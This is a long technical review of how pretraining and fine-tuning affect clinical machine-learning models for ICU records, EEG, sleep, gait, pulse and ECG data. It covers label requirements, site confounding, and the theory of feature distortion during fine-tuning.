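*Can We Generate Portable Representations for Clinical Time Series Data Using LLMs?* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests Record2Vec, a method that tries to reduce the need for local stays by changing the model's input. A frozen large language model writes a short summary of 48 hours of measurements, much like a doctor's handover note. A second frozen model turns the summary into a list of numbers, and only a small predictor that uses this list is trained on patients. The idea is that words such as "rising lactate" mean the same at every hospital, even if the units, variable names and testing schedules differ.

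Ji and colleagues trained predictors on MIMIC-IV or HiRID and tested them on PPICU, a dataset from a separate hospital system, without using any PPICU labels. For death in hospital, Record2Vec had an AUROC of 0.72 whether it was trained on MIMIC-IV or HiRID. The three methods that fill in a grid, like the one Jagd and colleagues used, scored 0.50, which is chance level.

| Death in hospital, tested on PPICU | Trained on PPICU | Trained on HiRID | Trained on MIMIC-IV |
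|---|---|---|---|
| Record2Vec | 0.890 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Grid, last value carried forward | 0.868 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TimesFM features, frozen | 0.658 | 0.64 | 0.69 |

The chance-level scores probably come more from mismatched inputs than from intensive care itself. The three datasets have between 60 and 75 variables each, and the sets differ. Burger and colleagues mapped every hospital's records onto the same variables and predicted deterioration on HiRID with AUROCs above 0.90 without any local training. Record2Vec's advantage would therefore likely be smaller against a network with carefully matched inputs, although Record2Vec is meant to avoid that slow and expensive matching.

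Even Record2Vec performs much worse without local labels, with an AUROC of 0.72 compared with 0.890 when trained on PPICU. To see how few local examples would close that gap, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned the transferred predictors on 16, 64 or 512 examples from the target hospital. They report that their summaries improve learning from such small sets.

Sixteen examples are too few to learn much about rare outcomes. At the death rates in Jagd and colleagues' datasets, 16 stays would include one or two deaths. By contrast, each example supplies dozens of values for forecasting, and several yes-or-no answers for predicting which blood tests doctors will order. A result with 16 examples is therefore much more believable for those two tasks than for mortality.

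Older work on very small units has the same limit. *Deep Multi-Modal Transfer Learning for Augmented Patient Acuity Assessment* pretrained a recurrent network on 48,400 ordinary stays and transferred it to a specially equipped unit with only 51. The paper reports all its results on those 51 stays, so one or two patients could change the comparison. *Using Domain Adaptation and Inductive Transfer Learning to Improve Patient Outcome Prediction* used far larger groups, with 55,689 source admissions and MIMIC-III as the target. It recommends that units without their own data infrastructure either use the pretrained model as it is, accepting weaker performance, or fine-tune it on a small amount of local data.

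An intensive care unit may not need local training for forecasting tasks. In *Can one model fit all?*, Pucher, Dada and colleagues (2026) compared general-purpose forecasting models with models built for each task, using data from University Hospital Essen, two smaller hospitals nearby and MIMIC-IV. The six tasks included forecasting vital signs, laboratory values and hospital capacity. Without local training, the general models often came close to the task-specific ones. After fine-tuning, Chronos ranked among the best models 19 times and TimesFM 18 times, compared with 21 times for ensembles built automatically for each task.

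In this comparison, fine-tuning at best matched strong local models. The general models did transfer better between hospitals, which matters more to a small unit. But accurate forecasts don't guarantee good decisions. When Pucher and colleagues turned the forecasts into yes-or-no alerts, the share of correct alerts depended on the forecasting strategy.

TimesFM also did much worse at predicting death in Ji and colleagues' tests. Even when the predictor was trained and tested on PPICU, TimesFM's frozen features gave an AUROC of 0.658, compared with 0.868 for carrying the last value forward. TimesFM processes one variable at a time, and Ji and colleagues averaged its features over all the variables, which probably hid combinations of signs that indicate danger. A model that forecasts heart rate well is therefore not necessarily a good starting point for predicting outcomes.

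### How long a unit would take to collect enough

For predicting death in hospital, the evidence supports full fine-tuning once a unit has roughly 500 to 1,000 local stays. With fewer, it is safer to use the pretrained model unchanged or train only a new output layer, since 100 stays contain too few deaths to train or check anything larger. Training from scratch matches fine-tuning somewhere between 7,000 stays, on MIMIC-IV, and more than 60,000, in the Stuttgart test. The upper figures come from models pretrained on much larger datasets, and were reported by the group that built those models.

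Admission rates help put those numbers in context. The Amsterdam dataset has 23,106 admissions from 2003 to 2016, or about 1,700 a year, and HiRID has 33,905 from 2008 to 2016, or about 3,800 a year. At those rates:

| Local stays | Time to collect them |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10 days to 3 weeks |
| 1,000 | 3 to 7 months |
| 10,000 | 3 to 6 years |
| 60,000 | 16 to 36 years |

A unit of this size can collect enough stays for fine-tuning within a year. It would need several years to reach the lowest break-even size, and its earliest records would be out of date by then, as the drop between the older and newer Boston data suggests. A single unit is therefore unlikely to reach the size at which training a network from scratch is better, unless its patients are as unusual as those in Zigong. Boosted trees remain a strong alternative at any of these sizes, though only the HiRID experiment compared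 them with fine-tuned networks at a range of sizes.

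## Do the counts hold for brain, pulse and movement recordings?

The ECG and intensive care counts don't transfer directly to brain, pulse and movement recordings, because developers cut these long recordings into short segments for training. A 20-minute EEG gives 600 two-second segments, so a study with 10,000 training segments may have recorded fewer than 20 people. In a 2019 review of 154 deep-learning studies of EEG, half the datasets had fewer than 13 participants and only six had more than 250 (cited in Bomatter and Gouk, 2025, *Is Limited Participant Diversity Impeding EEG-based Machine Learning?*).

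The number of people needed depends mostly on how many separate labels each person supplies. In sleep staging, an expert labels every half-minute of the night, and a model can get close to its best performance with a few dozen people. Classifying an EEG as normal or abnormal gives only one label per person, and performance keeps improving up to several hundred people.

### What more people add that more segments don't

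Bomatter and Gouk treat an EEG dataset as a two-level sample. Researchers draw $n$ people from a population, then draw $m$ segments from each person's recording. All of one person's segments reflect that person's brain rhythms and skull.

A model that has seen few people can therefore do well on them and badly on anyone new. Learning theory predicts how fast the gap between the error on the training data and the error on new people shrinks. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is

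$$\text{gap} \sim \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{mn}}.$$

With 50 people and 200 segments each, the two terms are 0.141 and 0.010, which add up to 0.151. Doubling the segments per person only lowers the total to 0.148, while doubling the number of people lowers it to 0.107. These totals leave out the constants that multiply each term. If people hardly differ on a task, the constant on the $1/\sqrt{n}$ term is small, and the result depends mainly on the total number of segments.

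Bomatter and Gouk tested which case applies by varying $n$ and $m$ separately on three datasets, each with more than 1,000 people. They evaluated every model on the same held-out people and repeated the baseline experiments with 25 random draws of training data.

| Dataset | Task | Labels | What raised accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TUAB (Temple University Hospital) | Normal or abnormal EEG | One per person | More people |
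| CAUEEG (Chung-Ang University Hospital) | Normal, mild cognitive impairment or dementia | One per person | More people |
| PhysioNet 2018 | Five sleep stages | One per half-minute | More people or more segments |

On TUAB, adding segments from the same people made almost no difference, but spreading a fixed number of segments over more people helped. The same was true of the dementia task. On sleep staging, using 25 people with as many segments as possible worked as well as using 400 people with five segments each.

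Much of this difference comes from the labels. A neurologist judges a whole EEG to be abnormal, so the 320th segment from that patient has the same label as the first. But a single night of sleep normally contains all the sleep stages. Bomatter and Gouk add that an EEG can be abnormal for many reasons, from epileptic discharges to general slowing, and a small group of patients will include only some of them.

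On all three tasks, accuracy rose steeply from 25 people to several hundred and then flattened. Near the top of the range, recruiting another 1,600 people would add only about one percentage point. Like McKeen and colleagues, Bomatter and Gouk used the full validation set at every training size, so the accuracy they report for 25 people is probably too high.

### Pretraining mostly replaced segments

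Bomatter and Gouk also tested LaBraM, an EEG transformer pretrained without labels on 16 datasets with about 500 people in total. They fine-tuned all its weights and compared it with the same network trained from random weights. They tuned the learning rate for each version, and the best rate for fine-tuning was 100 to 200 times lower than the best rate for training from random weights.

Pretraining improved accuracy at every dataset size except the smallest. On TUAB, the pretrained network fine-tuned on 10 to 20 segments per person matched the network trained from scratch on 320. The label efficiency ratio, counted in segments, is between 0.03 and 0.06, which is better than almost any figure in the ECG literature.

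The ratio in that comparison is 1 when counted in people, because both networks trained on the same number of patients. The neurologist reads each EEG once, however many segments the software cuts from it, so the saving in segments doesn't reduce the labelling work. Pretraining also helped when there were few participants, which suggests that it somewhat reduces the number of people needed, but Bomatter and Gouk don't say by how much.

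The choice of baseline matters here, as it did for ECGs. Trained from scratch, LaBraM did slightly worse than two much smaller networks on TUAB and CAUEEG, and much worse on sleep staging. Pretraining brought it up to their level or a little above. But on sleep staging, the pretrained model matched the small convolutional network only when that network was also limited to the 15-second segments that LaBraM requires, instead of the usual 30 seconds.

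### Sleep staging with dozens of people

In *Stanford Sleep Bench*, Kjaer, Thapa and colleagues (2025) pretrained networks on overnight recordings from a sleep clinic, froze them, and trained a prediction network on top with labels from 1, 8, 64, 256, 512 or 1,024 people. They drew three training sets of each size.

The best methods were contrastive, meaning they trained the network to match brain, breathing, heart and muscle signals recorded at the same moment. One of them reached about 95% of its full-data AUROC for sleep staging with 64 people. That is an AUROC of about 0.775 compared with 0.816, or 87% of the improvement over chance. Diagnosing sleep apnoea, which has one label per person, took 1,024 people to reach 94% of full performance. Bomatter and Gouk found the same difference between tasks.

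The baselines had no pretraining and fed simple summaries of the signals to the same prediction network. With 1,024 people, they still staged sleep poorly. With the full training set of 12,952 recordings, the gap had become small, with the better baseline scoring 0.810 and the best pretrained network 0.823. The break-even size is therefore probably above 1,000 people. On apnoea, the baselines scored at most 0.688, against 0.830 with pretraining.

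Two features of this design favour pretraining. Neither baseline was a network designed for sleep staging, and the pretraining recordings were the same 12,952 nights that the labels came from. Pretraining on the same recordings would be realistic for a clinic with a large unlabelled archive, but not for one that downloads a model built elsewhere.

Carter and Tarassenko (2026), in *Hypnos*, used stronger baselines. They retrained two established sleep-staging networks, U-Sleep and SleepTransformer, on 1% to 100% of the labelled recordings and shrank the validation set by the same proportion. They pretrained their own model, Hypnos, on unlabelled overnight recordings to predict the next second of each signal, then kept it frozen and trained only a small classifier.

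Hypnos did better than U-Sleep at every fraction of the labels. On MrOS, a study of older men that contributed no training labels, Hypnos with 1% of the labels matched U-Sleep with all of them. The whole collection has just over 20,000 recordings, so 1% is at most about 200 nights.

The abstract's claim of 100 times less labelled data rests on that result, but the result depends on the choice of both models. The next table gives Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement with an expert beyond chance, when every model had all the labels. The pretrained models had a linear output layer.

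| Model | SHHS (supplied training nights) | MrOS (did not) |
|---|---|---|
| U-Sleep, from scratch | 0.799 | 0.730 |
| SleepTransformer, from scratch | 0.806 | 0.753 |
| SleepFM, pretrained | 0.716 | 0.658 |
| OSF, pretrained | 0.791 | 0.740 |
| sleep2vec, pretrained | 0.763 | 0.751 |
| Hypnos, pretrained | 0.811 | 0.799 |

On SHHS, three of the four pretrained models scored below both networks trained from scratch, so the full training set was already larger than their break-even size. Hypnos scored only 0.005 higher than SleepTransformer.

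Some sleep papers report the size of small training sets in a unit that doesn't show how many people were included. *OSF* (2026) samples a fixed number of half-minute examples for each class. An eight-hour night has 960 half-minutes, so 100 examples of each sleep stage could come from a handful of people or from several hundred, and the results would probably differ.

A clinic may not need its own labels for sleep staging. In *Fully-automated sleep staging* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model on recordings from two centres, mostly from patients with Parkinson's disease or a related sleep disorder. At a third centre, the median kappa rose from 0.64 to 0.69, and further tuning on that centre's own recordings brought no significant improvement.

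### Freezing of gait and the 50-minute figure

Freezing of gait is a symptom of Parkinson's disease in which people briefly can't step forward although they are trying to walk. Experts measure it by going through video of walking tests frame by frame. Yang, Carlon and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning for freezing of gait assessment using inertial measurement units*, trained a network to measure it from movement sensors on the pelvis, lower legs and feet. The pretraining set had 85 people from KU Leuven in Belgium, with 845 minutes of expert-labelled walking.

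They then tested the network on 256 people from six other cohorts, which differed in walking tasks, number of sensors, symptom severity and how experts defined a freeze. In one cohort, Mobilise-D, 46 of the 156 people came from the pretraining hospital, Leuven.

The main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), applied to the percentage of time each person spent frozen. It can be written as

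$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{people}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}},$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{people}}$ is the variance between people, $\sigma^2_{\text{rater}}$ comes from one rater giving consistently higher values than the other, and $\sigma^2_{\text{error}}$ is the remaining disagreement. The two raters here are the expert and the network. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement.

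Suppose an expert scores three people as frozen for 0%, 20% and 40% of the time, and the network scores them at 10%, 30% and 50%. The ICC is 0.89. If the expert's scores are instead 0%, 2% and 4% and the network's are 10%, 12% and 14%, every error is still ten percentage points, but the ICC is 0.07. A cohort of mildly affected people will therefore tend to have a low ICC, even when the network's errors are no larger than in a cohort with a wider range of severity.

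At Leuven, the network had an ICC of 0.886. On the six other cohorts, its average was 0.562 without any adaptation. Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned it on between 10 and 360 minutes of labelled recordings from each cohort, and trained the same architecture from scratch on the same minutes. They held out a seventh of the participants at a time for testing. These are the ICCs for time frozen with 50 minutes of training data:

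| Cohort | People | Unadapted | Fine-tuned | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 7 | 0.616 | 0.847 | **0.932** |
| Twente | 21 | 0.610 | 0.838 | **0.961** |
| Federal University of ABC | 35 | 0.417 | 0.625 | **0.676** |
| Radboud | 25 | 0.481 | **0.761** | 0.444 |
| Xuanwu | 12 | 0.824 | **0.845** | 0.522 |
| Mobilise-D | 156 | 0.426 | **0.478** | 0.337 |
| Average | | 0.562 | **0.732** | 0.645 |

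Fine-tuning beat the unadapted network in all six cohorts, but training from scratch beat fine-tuning in three of them, where the break-even size is presumably below 50 minutes. Fine-tuning's average lead over training from scratch was 0.087, but the differences ranged from −0.12 at Twente to +0.32 at Xuanwu. With differences this varied, six cohorts are too few to rule out chance.

These results also weaken the ECG studies' lesson that pretraining helps most when its labels resemble the target task, because here the task was identical. But the Twente and Federal cohorts used a single leg sensor, and the researchers filled the missing channels with zeros, which the pretrained network had not learned to handle. At Stanford, the experts appear to have counted long stretches of shuffling as freezing, which the Leuven labels did not. Mismatched sensors can't fully explain the results, because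 Xuanwu also had only one or two sensors and fine-tuning won easily there.

The result also depends on the measure. For the number of freezing episodes, fine-tuning did better than training from scratch in five of the six cohorts, with an average ICC of 0.623 against 0.407. The case for fine-tuning would therefore be stronger at a clinic that wants to count episodes than at one that wants to measure time frozen.

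### Reading the gait learning curve

Yang and colleagues report that fine-tuning levelled off at about 50 minutes of data. Training from scratch levelled off at 90 minutes for time frozen (ICC 0.708) and at 270 minutes for the number of episodes (ICC 0.528). They defined levelling off as the point after which more data added no more than 0.01.

Part of this flatness comes from the averaging, which carries each cohort's last score forward after its data runs out. Stanford ran out at 60 minutes, the Federal cohort at 120, and Mobilise-D and Xuanwu at about 150. Beyond 150 minutes, only Radboud and Twente could still change the average, and an improvement of 0.03 in both would raise it by just 0.01. The curves show that the fine-tuned network improves sooner, but not whether training from scratch would eventually catch up.

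A bigger problem for planning is that a total in minutes doesn't show how many participants are needed. Yang and colleagues point out that 50 minutes could be five Stanford participants with ten minutes each or 50 Mobilise-D participants with one minute each. The total is also recording time, and an expert needs longer than that to label the video frame by frame.

At Radboud, simulated expert review of the model's output, which is cheaper than labelling, worked better than fine-tuning. The walking task included deliberate stops, which the unadapted network misclassified as freezing. Simulating an expert who deleted every false alarm in the trials without freezing raised the ICC from 0.481 to 0.893, compared with 0.761 after fine-tuning on 50 minutes of data. A real reviewer would miss some errors, so 0.893 is an upper estimate, but the result is still a good reason to check what kind of mistake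 a model makes before paying for labels.

### From brain waves to pulse waves and movement

A hospital may have no pretrained model for its type of signal. Geenjaar and Lu (2025) tested whether a network pretrained on sleep EEG is useful for other signals. Their network, CiTrus, is a small convolutional network followed by a transformer. They pretrained it to reconstruct hidden parts of the EEG, or the frequency content of those parts. They then fine-tuned it on pulse waves, ECGs, muscle signals and movement sensors, and compared it with several other architectures, both pretrained and trained from scratch.

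The pulse-wave task was to tell whether a person was resting, stressed, amused or meditating, from one minute of signal. Pretraining on frequency content helped clearly:

| AUROC by share of training data | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| CiTrus, pretrained on EEG | 0.795 | 0.817 | 0.832 |
| CiTrus, from scratch | 0.724 | 0.742 | 0.777 |
| Best from-scratch network | 0.768 | 0.777 | 0.811 |

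The pretrained network with 10% of the data beat the same network trained from scratch on 50%, so pretraining reduced the number of labelled segments needed at least fivefold. The best from-scratch network was a convolutional design, and the pretrained network needed 20% of the data to beat the score it reached with 50%, a reduction of about two and a half times.

These savings are again counted in segments. When Geenjaar and Lu cut the pulse, ECG and activity data, they kept at least one segment from every training participant. Their smallest setting therefore simulates a clinic that recorded every patient but labelled only a little of each recording, rather than a clinic with few patients.

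The muscle-signal dataset is a more extreme case, with only three people: one healthy, one with nerve disease and one with muscle disease. Each segment's label is the person it came from. Geenjaar and Lu split the data by segment, so the network had seen all three people in training. A high score shows that it can tell these three apart, but does not measure how well it would classify a fourth patient. The largest gain from pretraining in the comparison, 49% for a model called bioFAME, was on this dataset. Even with that gain, bioFAME reached only 71% accuracy, while a small convolutional network trained from scratch reached 97%.

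On ECGs, pretraining CiTrus raised the average of three measures by 8.3% with the least data. Nearly all of this gain came from accuracy, which rose from 69% to 82%. The AUROC for detecting atrial fibrillation stayed close to chance, rising from 0.555 to 0.559. Hypnos, whose pretraining data included ECG channels, detects atrial fibrillation in other datasets with AUROCs above 0.98.

Movement signals gave mixed results. On a dataset of everyday activities such as walking and climbing stairs, frequency pretraining made CiTrus 6.5% worse with the least data and had no effect once 50% of the data was used. On a hand-gesture dataset, it improved CiTrus by 11.8% with the least data. Brain-wave data seem to be a poor substitute for movement data when choosing a pretrained model for movement sensors.

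Geenjaar and Lu report two findings that apply well beyond their own model. Earlier methods stretched or squeezed new recordings to the length of the pretraining segments, which makes a heartbeat appear slower or faster. Resampling them instead to the pretraining data's sampling rate improved pulse-wave results by 20% to 65%. Geenjaar and Lu also found that scores varied far more between test groups than between random seeds, with up to 47 times the variance, so a study that only repeats training with new seeds will badly understate its uncertainty.

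### Which ECG and intensive care patterns hold

The clearest exception to the ECG pattern is that the gain from pretraining grew with more labels in one EEG benchmark, whereas it usually shrank with ECGs and intensive care stays. *Benchmarking EEG Foundation Models at Scale* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned ten EEG foundation models on 2% to 100% of the training data for a wide range of tasks, and trained the same architectures from scratch. The average gain from pretraining rose from 0.4 points with 2% of the data to 8.2 points with all of it.

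Chen and colleagues suggest that pretrained features need enough labels before fine-tuning can adapt them to a task. The size of EEG datasets probably matters too. With 2% of a small dataset, both networks may learn almost nothing, which leaves little room for a gain. Even when used in full, many EEG datasets have too few people for a large network trained from scratch to catch up. The experiment may therefore have used too few labels to show the gain from pretraining shrinking, as it did for ECGs. This is a guess, because percentages averaged over many datasets can't be turned into a break-even size.

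The failure at the smallest sizes does also occur in intensive care, where full fine-tuning on 100 stays did worse than training from scratch on two of three datasets. LaBraM likewise gained nothing from pretraining in the smallest setting. Fully fine-tuning a large network on a tiny dataset is unreliable for all these signals.

With more labels, full fine-tuning usually beats training only the output layer (linear probing). In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), most EEG foundation models beat two small networks trained from scratch after full fine-tuning, but with linear probing only five beat the stronger of the two. *Pulse-PPG* (2025) reports the same advantage for full fine-tuning on pulse waves. Sleep staging is a partial exception, since the frozen Hypnos model did better than networks trained from scratch.

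Small or general-purpose networks also remain competitive. *Machine-learning for photoplethysmography analysis* (2025) found that convolutional networks generally did best on pulse waves, but smaller models and hand-designed features could match them on some tasks. For sleep staging, *Introducing Multimodal Paradigm for Learning Sleep Staging PSG via General-Purpose Model* (2025) found no clear advantage for two EEG foundation models over general-purpose models pretrained without body signals. In the larger benchmark by Chen and colleagues, EEG foundation models beat specialised networks trained from scratch on most tasks, so the result depends on the model as well as the task.

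More pretraining data helped, as it seemed to for ECGs. Chen and colleagues pretrained one architecture on between 600 and 30,000 hours of EEG. The largest set gave an average score 6.7 points higher than the smallest in tests on people who were also in the fine-tuning data, and 4.2 points higher on new people, the case that matters for diagnosis.

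## How can fine-tuning at one hospital damage what the model learned before?

Fine-tuning on one hospital's records can make a pretrained model worse for other patients in three ways. The model can overfit those records. It can rely on features of the site, such as which machine recorded an ECG, that predict the diagnosis there but not elsewhere. Training can also distort the pretrained features by adjusting them for the kinds of patients the hospital treats but not for others, so that one output layer no longer suits both groups. All three problems can lower the AUROC at another hospital, but more labels from the same hospital reliably reduce only overfitting.

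### Overfitting

A large network can fit 176 ECGs perfectly with a huge number of weight settings. Fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same training error and differ only in their starting weights, as Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*. Pretraining helps because it probably starts the weights near a good solution, but minimising the training error doesn't stop them from drifting away from it to fit noise. In *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, Boursier and Flammarion (2026) simulated several ways of fine-tuning a small network. Every method that changed the pretrained layer reached almost zero training error, but the methods' errors on new records differed widely.

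Overfitting also worsens predictions for new patients at the tuning hospital, so a local validation set can reveal it, and it decreases as the number of labelled records grows. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on images in which tuning only the head could do better with very few examples, but full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class. The small Brugada training set, with about 44 cases, is just above that threshold, though results on photographs are only a rough guide to ECGs.

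### Features of the site

A network can often identify where an ECG was recorded. In *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification*, Leinonen, Wong and colleagues (2024) combined 103,438 ECGs from five sources in China, the United States and Europe and trained a network to name the source. It was right about 97% of the time, compared with 42% for always guessing the largest source. Differences in equipment probably help the network, since hospitals' ECG machines use different filter settings, which *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning* lists as a possible source of bias. Electrode positions also affect the recording. In *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording*, Rjoob, Bond and colleagues (2021) built a network to detect misplaced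 electrodes.

This information is harmful when it is linked to the diagnosis. Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026, *PhysioTRACE*) studied 8,888 PTB-XL ECGs from two devices at the same site. Of the ECGs from one device, 82% were normal, compared with 29% from the other. If the devices had recorded equal numbers of ECGs, a model that identified only the device would separate normal from abnormal ECGs with an AUROC of 0.77.

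To test whether a model relies on a link between device and diagnosis, Mussabayeva and colleagues trained two output layers on the same frozen features. They trained the first on the original data and the second on data reweighted so that device and diagnosis were unrelated. They then reweighted the test ECGs to reverse the link. The first layer's AUROC fell by 0.023 more than the second's for ECGFounder, and by 0.060 more for CLEF-Small, a pretrained model for single-lead ECGs. This difference was practically zero for another pair of devices with almost no link to diagnosis. It was 0.20 to 0.22 when the researchers deliberately tied the reference electrode of an EEG to the diagnosis.

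These output layers were trained on frozen networks, so tuning only the output layer doesn't prevent a model from relying on site features. The pretrained model may already encode the device, and the new output layer only has to put weight on it. Because the pretrained layers don't change, refitting the output layer on better-balanced data could repair the damage. The device was also partly a proxy for patient characteristics. A model using only age, sex and recording year had an excess drop of 0.061, so hardware doesn't explain the whole effect.

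In intensive care, the hour of a blood test can be as informative as the fact that staff ordered it, because hospitals take routine samples early in the morning. The review *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* reports that the hour of a test order predicts death, in some cases better than the test result. A model that learned to rely on those hours during fine-tuning would fail at a hospital with a different routine.

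Labelling rules also differ between sources. In the Leinonen data, 18% of the ECGs from the combined Shaoxing and Ningbo source are labelled atrial flutter and 4% atrial fibrillation, although fibrillation is much more common in practice. In the German source, 0.3% are labelled flutter. The gap probably reflects differences in labelling more than differences in patients, and a network fine-tuned on either source would learn that source's definition. *I-GraphECG* found that its model's recall for changes in the ST segment and T wave, the part of the ECG after the main spike, was sensitive to labelling conventions in two outside datasets.

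How common a disease is can affect both how a model ranks patients and the risks it estimates. *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays and found that they could also identify the hospital system and even the department. One network had an AUROC of about 0.93 on new patients from its training sites and 0.815 at an outside hospital system. When the two training sites had the same pneumonia rate, performance at the outside site remained steady.

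Even if a fine-tuned model ranks patients perfectly by risk, its risk estimates can be wrong at another hospital. Suppose a recording is three times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. If 25% of patients at the tuning hospital have the disease, the correct risk for a patient with this recording is 50%. At a hospital where only 5% have it, the correct risk is 14%, but the fine-tuned model still gives 50%.

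A network fine-tuned at one hospital can't use the hospital's identity to predict the outcome, because it is the same for every record, but it can still use differences between departments, machines and years. A single device can also drift with wear and software updates. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* warns that this drift can become correlated with the diagnosis when researchers recruit patients and healthy controls at different times. A simple check, used in *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, is to try to predict the outcome from machine brand, software version, location and cart number alone.

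### Distortion in a two-input example

Fine-tuning can distort what a model learned before, even with unlimited labels, no noise and no misleading site features. Suppose each patient has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the true answer at every hospital is $y = x_1 + x_2$. The pretrained network computes one feature, $b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$, with $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, so the feature equals $y$. The output layer, or head, multiplies this feature by a weight $v$ that starts at 0. At the hospital used for fine-tuning, $x_2$ is always 0.

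The model's error on the hospital's data is then proportional to $(vb_1 - 1)^2$, which doesn't depend on $b_2$. Head-only tuning changes only $v$, reaches $v = 1$, and gives the right answer for every patient at every hospital.

Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $b_1$ together. In gradient flow, which is training with infinitely small steps, they change at the rates

$$\dot v = -2c\,(vb_1-1)\,b_1,\qquad \dot b_1 = -2c\,(vb_1-1)\,v,\qquad \dot b_2 = 0,$$

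where $c$ is the average of $x_1^2$. Multiplying the first rate by $v$ and the second by $b_1$ gives the same quantity, so $v^2$ and $b_1^2$ always grow by equal amounts. Their difference stays at its starting value:

$$v^2 - b_1^2 = 0^2 - 1^2 = -1.$$

Training stops when $vb_1 = 1$. Substituting $b_1 = 1/v$ gives $v^4 + v^2 - 1 = 0$, so $v = 0.786$ and $b_1 = 1.272$. The model now fits every patient at the hospital, but for a patient elsewhere with $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, it predicts $vb_2 = 0.786$ instead of 1.

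Stopping early would not help, because the prediction for that patient equals $v$, which climbs from 0 to 0.786 and never gets closer to 1 than that. Adding a million more patients with $x_2 = 0$ would not help either.

Fitting the head first removes the error. Once $v = 1$, the training error is zero, so a second stage of full fine-tuning has nothing to correct and changes no weight. Training the pretrained layer more slowly than the head also helps, as the same calculation shows with a different learning rate for $b_1$:

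| Method | Final $v$ | Final $b_1$ | Prediction for $x_1=1$, $x_2=0$ | Prediction for $x_1=0$, $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head-only tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.786 | 1.272 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Full, pretrained layer 10 times slower | 0.957 | 1.045 | 1 | 0.957 |
| Full, pretrained layer 100 times slower | 0.995 | 1.005 | 1 | 0.995 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

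A network trained from scratch would do much worse than any of these. If all its weights started near zero, $b_2$ would stay near zero and the model would predict almost 0 for the outside patient. At another hospital, a distorted model can therefore do better than one trained from scratch but worse than the pretrained model with only a new head.

### The general result and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for a two-layer linear network, which predicts $v^\top Bx$. The matrix $B$ turns $d$ inputs into $k$ features, and the head $v$ combines them. For squared error summed over the training patients, the gradient for the pretrained layer is

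$$\nabla_B L = 2\,v\sum_i \left(v^\top Bx_i - y_i\right)x_i^\top.$$

Each row of this matrix is a weighted sum of the training inputs $x_i$. If a direction $u$ is at right angles to every training input, each product $x_i^\top u$ is zero, so training does not change $Bu$, the features for that direction. In the example, $x_2$ is such a direction. But the model uses the same head for all patients, so a head suited to the changed features gives wrong predictions from the unchanged ones.

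Their theorem puts a floor under the full fine-tuned model's error in the other population, $L_{\text{ood}}$, at every moment of training:

$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ge \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right).$$

Here $w_\star$ holds the true weights on the inputs. The other symbols express the conditions under which the theorem predicts harm:

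- The pretrained features are good. Their distance from ideal features, $\epsilon$, enters with a minus sign, so with moderately bad features the floor falls below zero and rules nothing out.
- The training data leave many directions uncovered. They span $m$ directions, where $m$ is less than $d-k$.
- The other population varies in the missing directions, which makes $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ positive.
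- The pretrained features respond partly to the missing directions, which makes $\cos\theta_{\max}$ positive.
- The head starts far from its ideal value, as a random or zero head usually does. The symbol $\varphi$ measures this distance.

The two-input example is too small to meet the second condition, but it can be solved exactly and works the same way as the proof. There, the head must change a lot to be right in the missing directions. Because the head and features change together, the features for local patients also change a lot, which makes the model wrong for them. The model is therefore wrong either for local patients or for patients who vary in the missing directions.

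A companion result shows that as the pretrained features approach perfection, the error of head-only tuning at other hospitals becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. At the tuning hospital, full fine-tuning has the lower error because it can correct small flaws in the features and head-only tuning can't.

### From images in 2022 to later tests

Kumar and colleagues tested the theory on photographs, drawings and satellite images, using networks that were standard in 2022. They fine-tuned on six datasets, then measured accuracy on new images of the same kind and on ten datasets whose images differed from the training images, such as photographs after training on drawings.

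| Method | Accuracy, same kind of images | Accuracy, shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head-only tuning | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

The training sets ranged from 20,000 to more than a million images, so a shortage of examples doesn't easily explain the loss. Even when the researchers used the shifted test images to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached only 61.3%, against 67.1% for head-only tuning. This is consistent with the theorem about early stopping.

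Measurements of the network's features only partly match the linear theory. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of shifted images by 0.0167. The features of familiar images moved more, as predicted, but the theory implies no movement at all in directions missing from the fine-tuning data, and the features of shifted images moved almost 90% as far. In a deep network, a weight that changes for one patient also affects the features of others.

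Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extended the analysis to more complex networks by approximating how outputs respond to small weight changes. In their formula, the features move in proportion to the head's errors at the start of fine-tuning, which supports fitting the head first. They also found that fitting the head first enlarges its weights, so the features need to move less to change the output. Larger head weights can make the predicted probabilities less accurate, but a simple rescaling can correct this.

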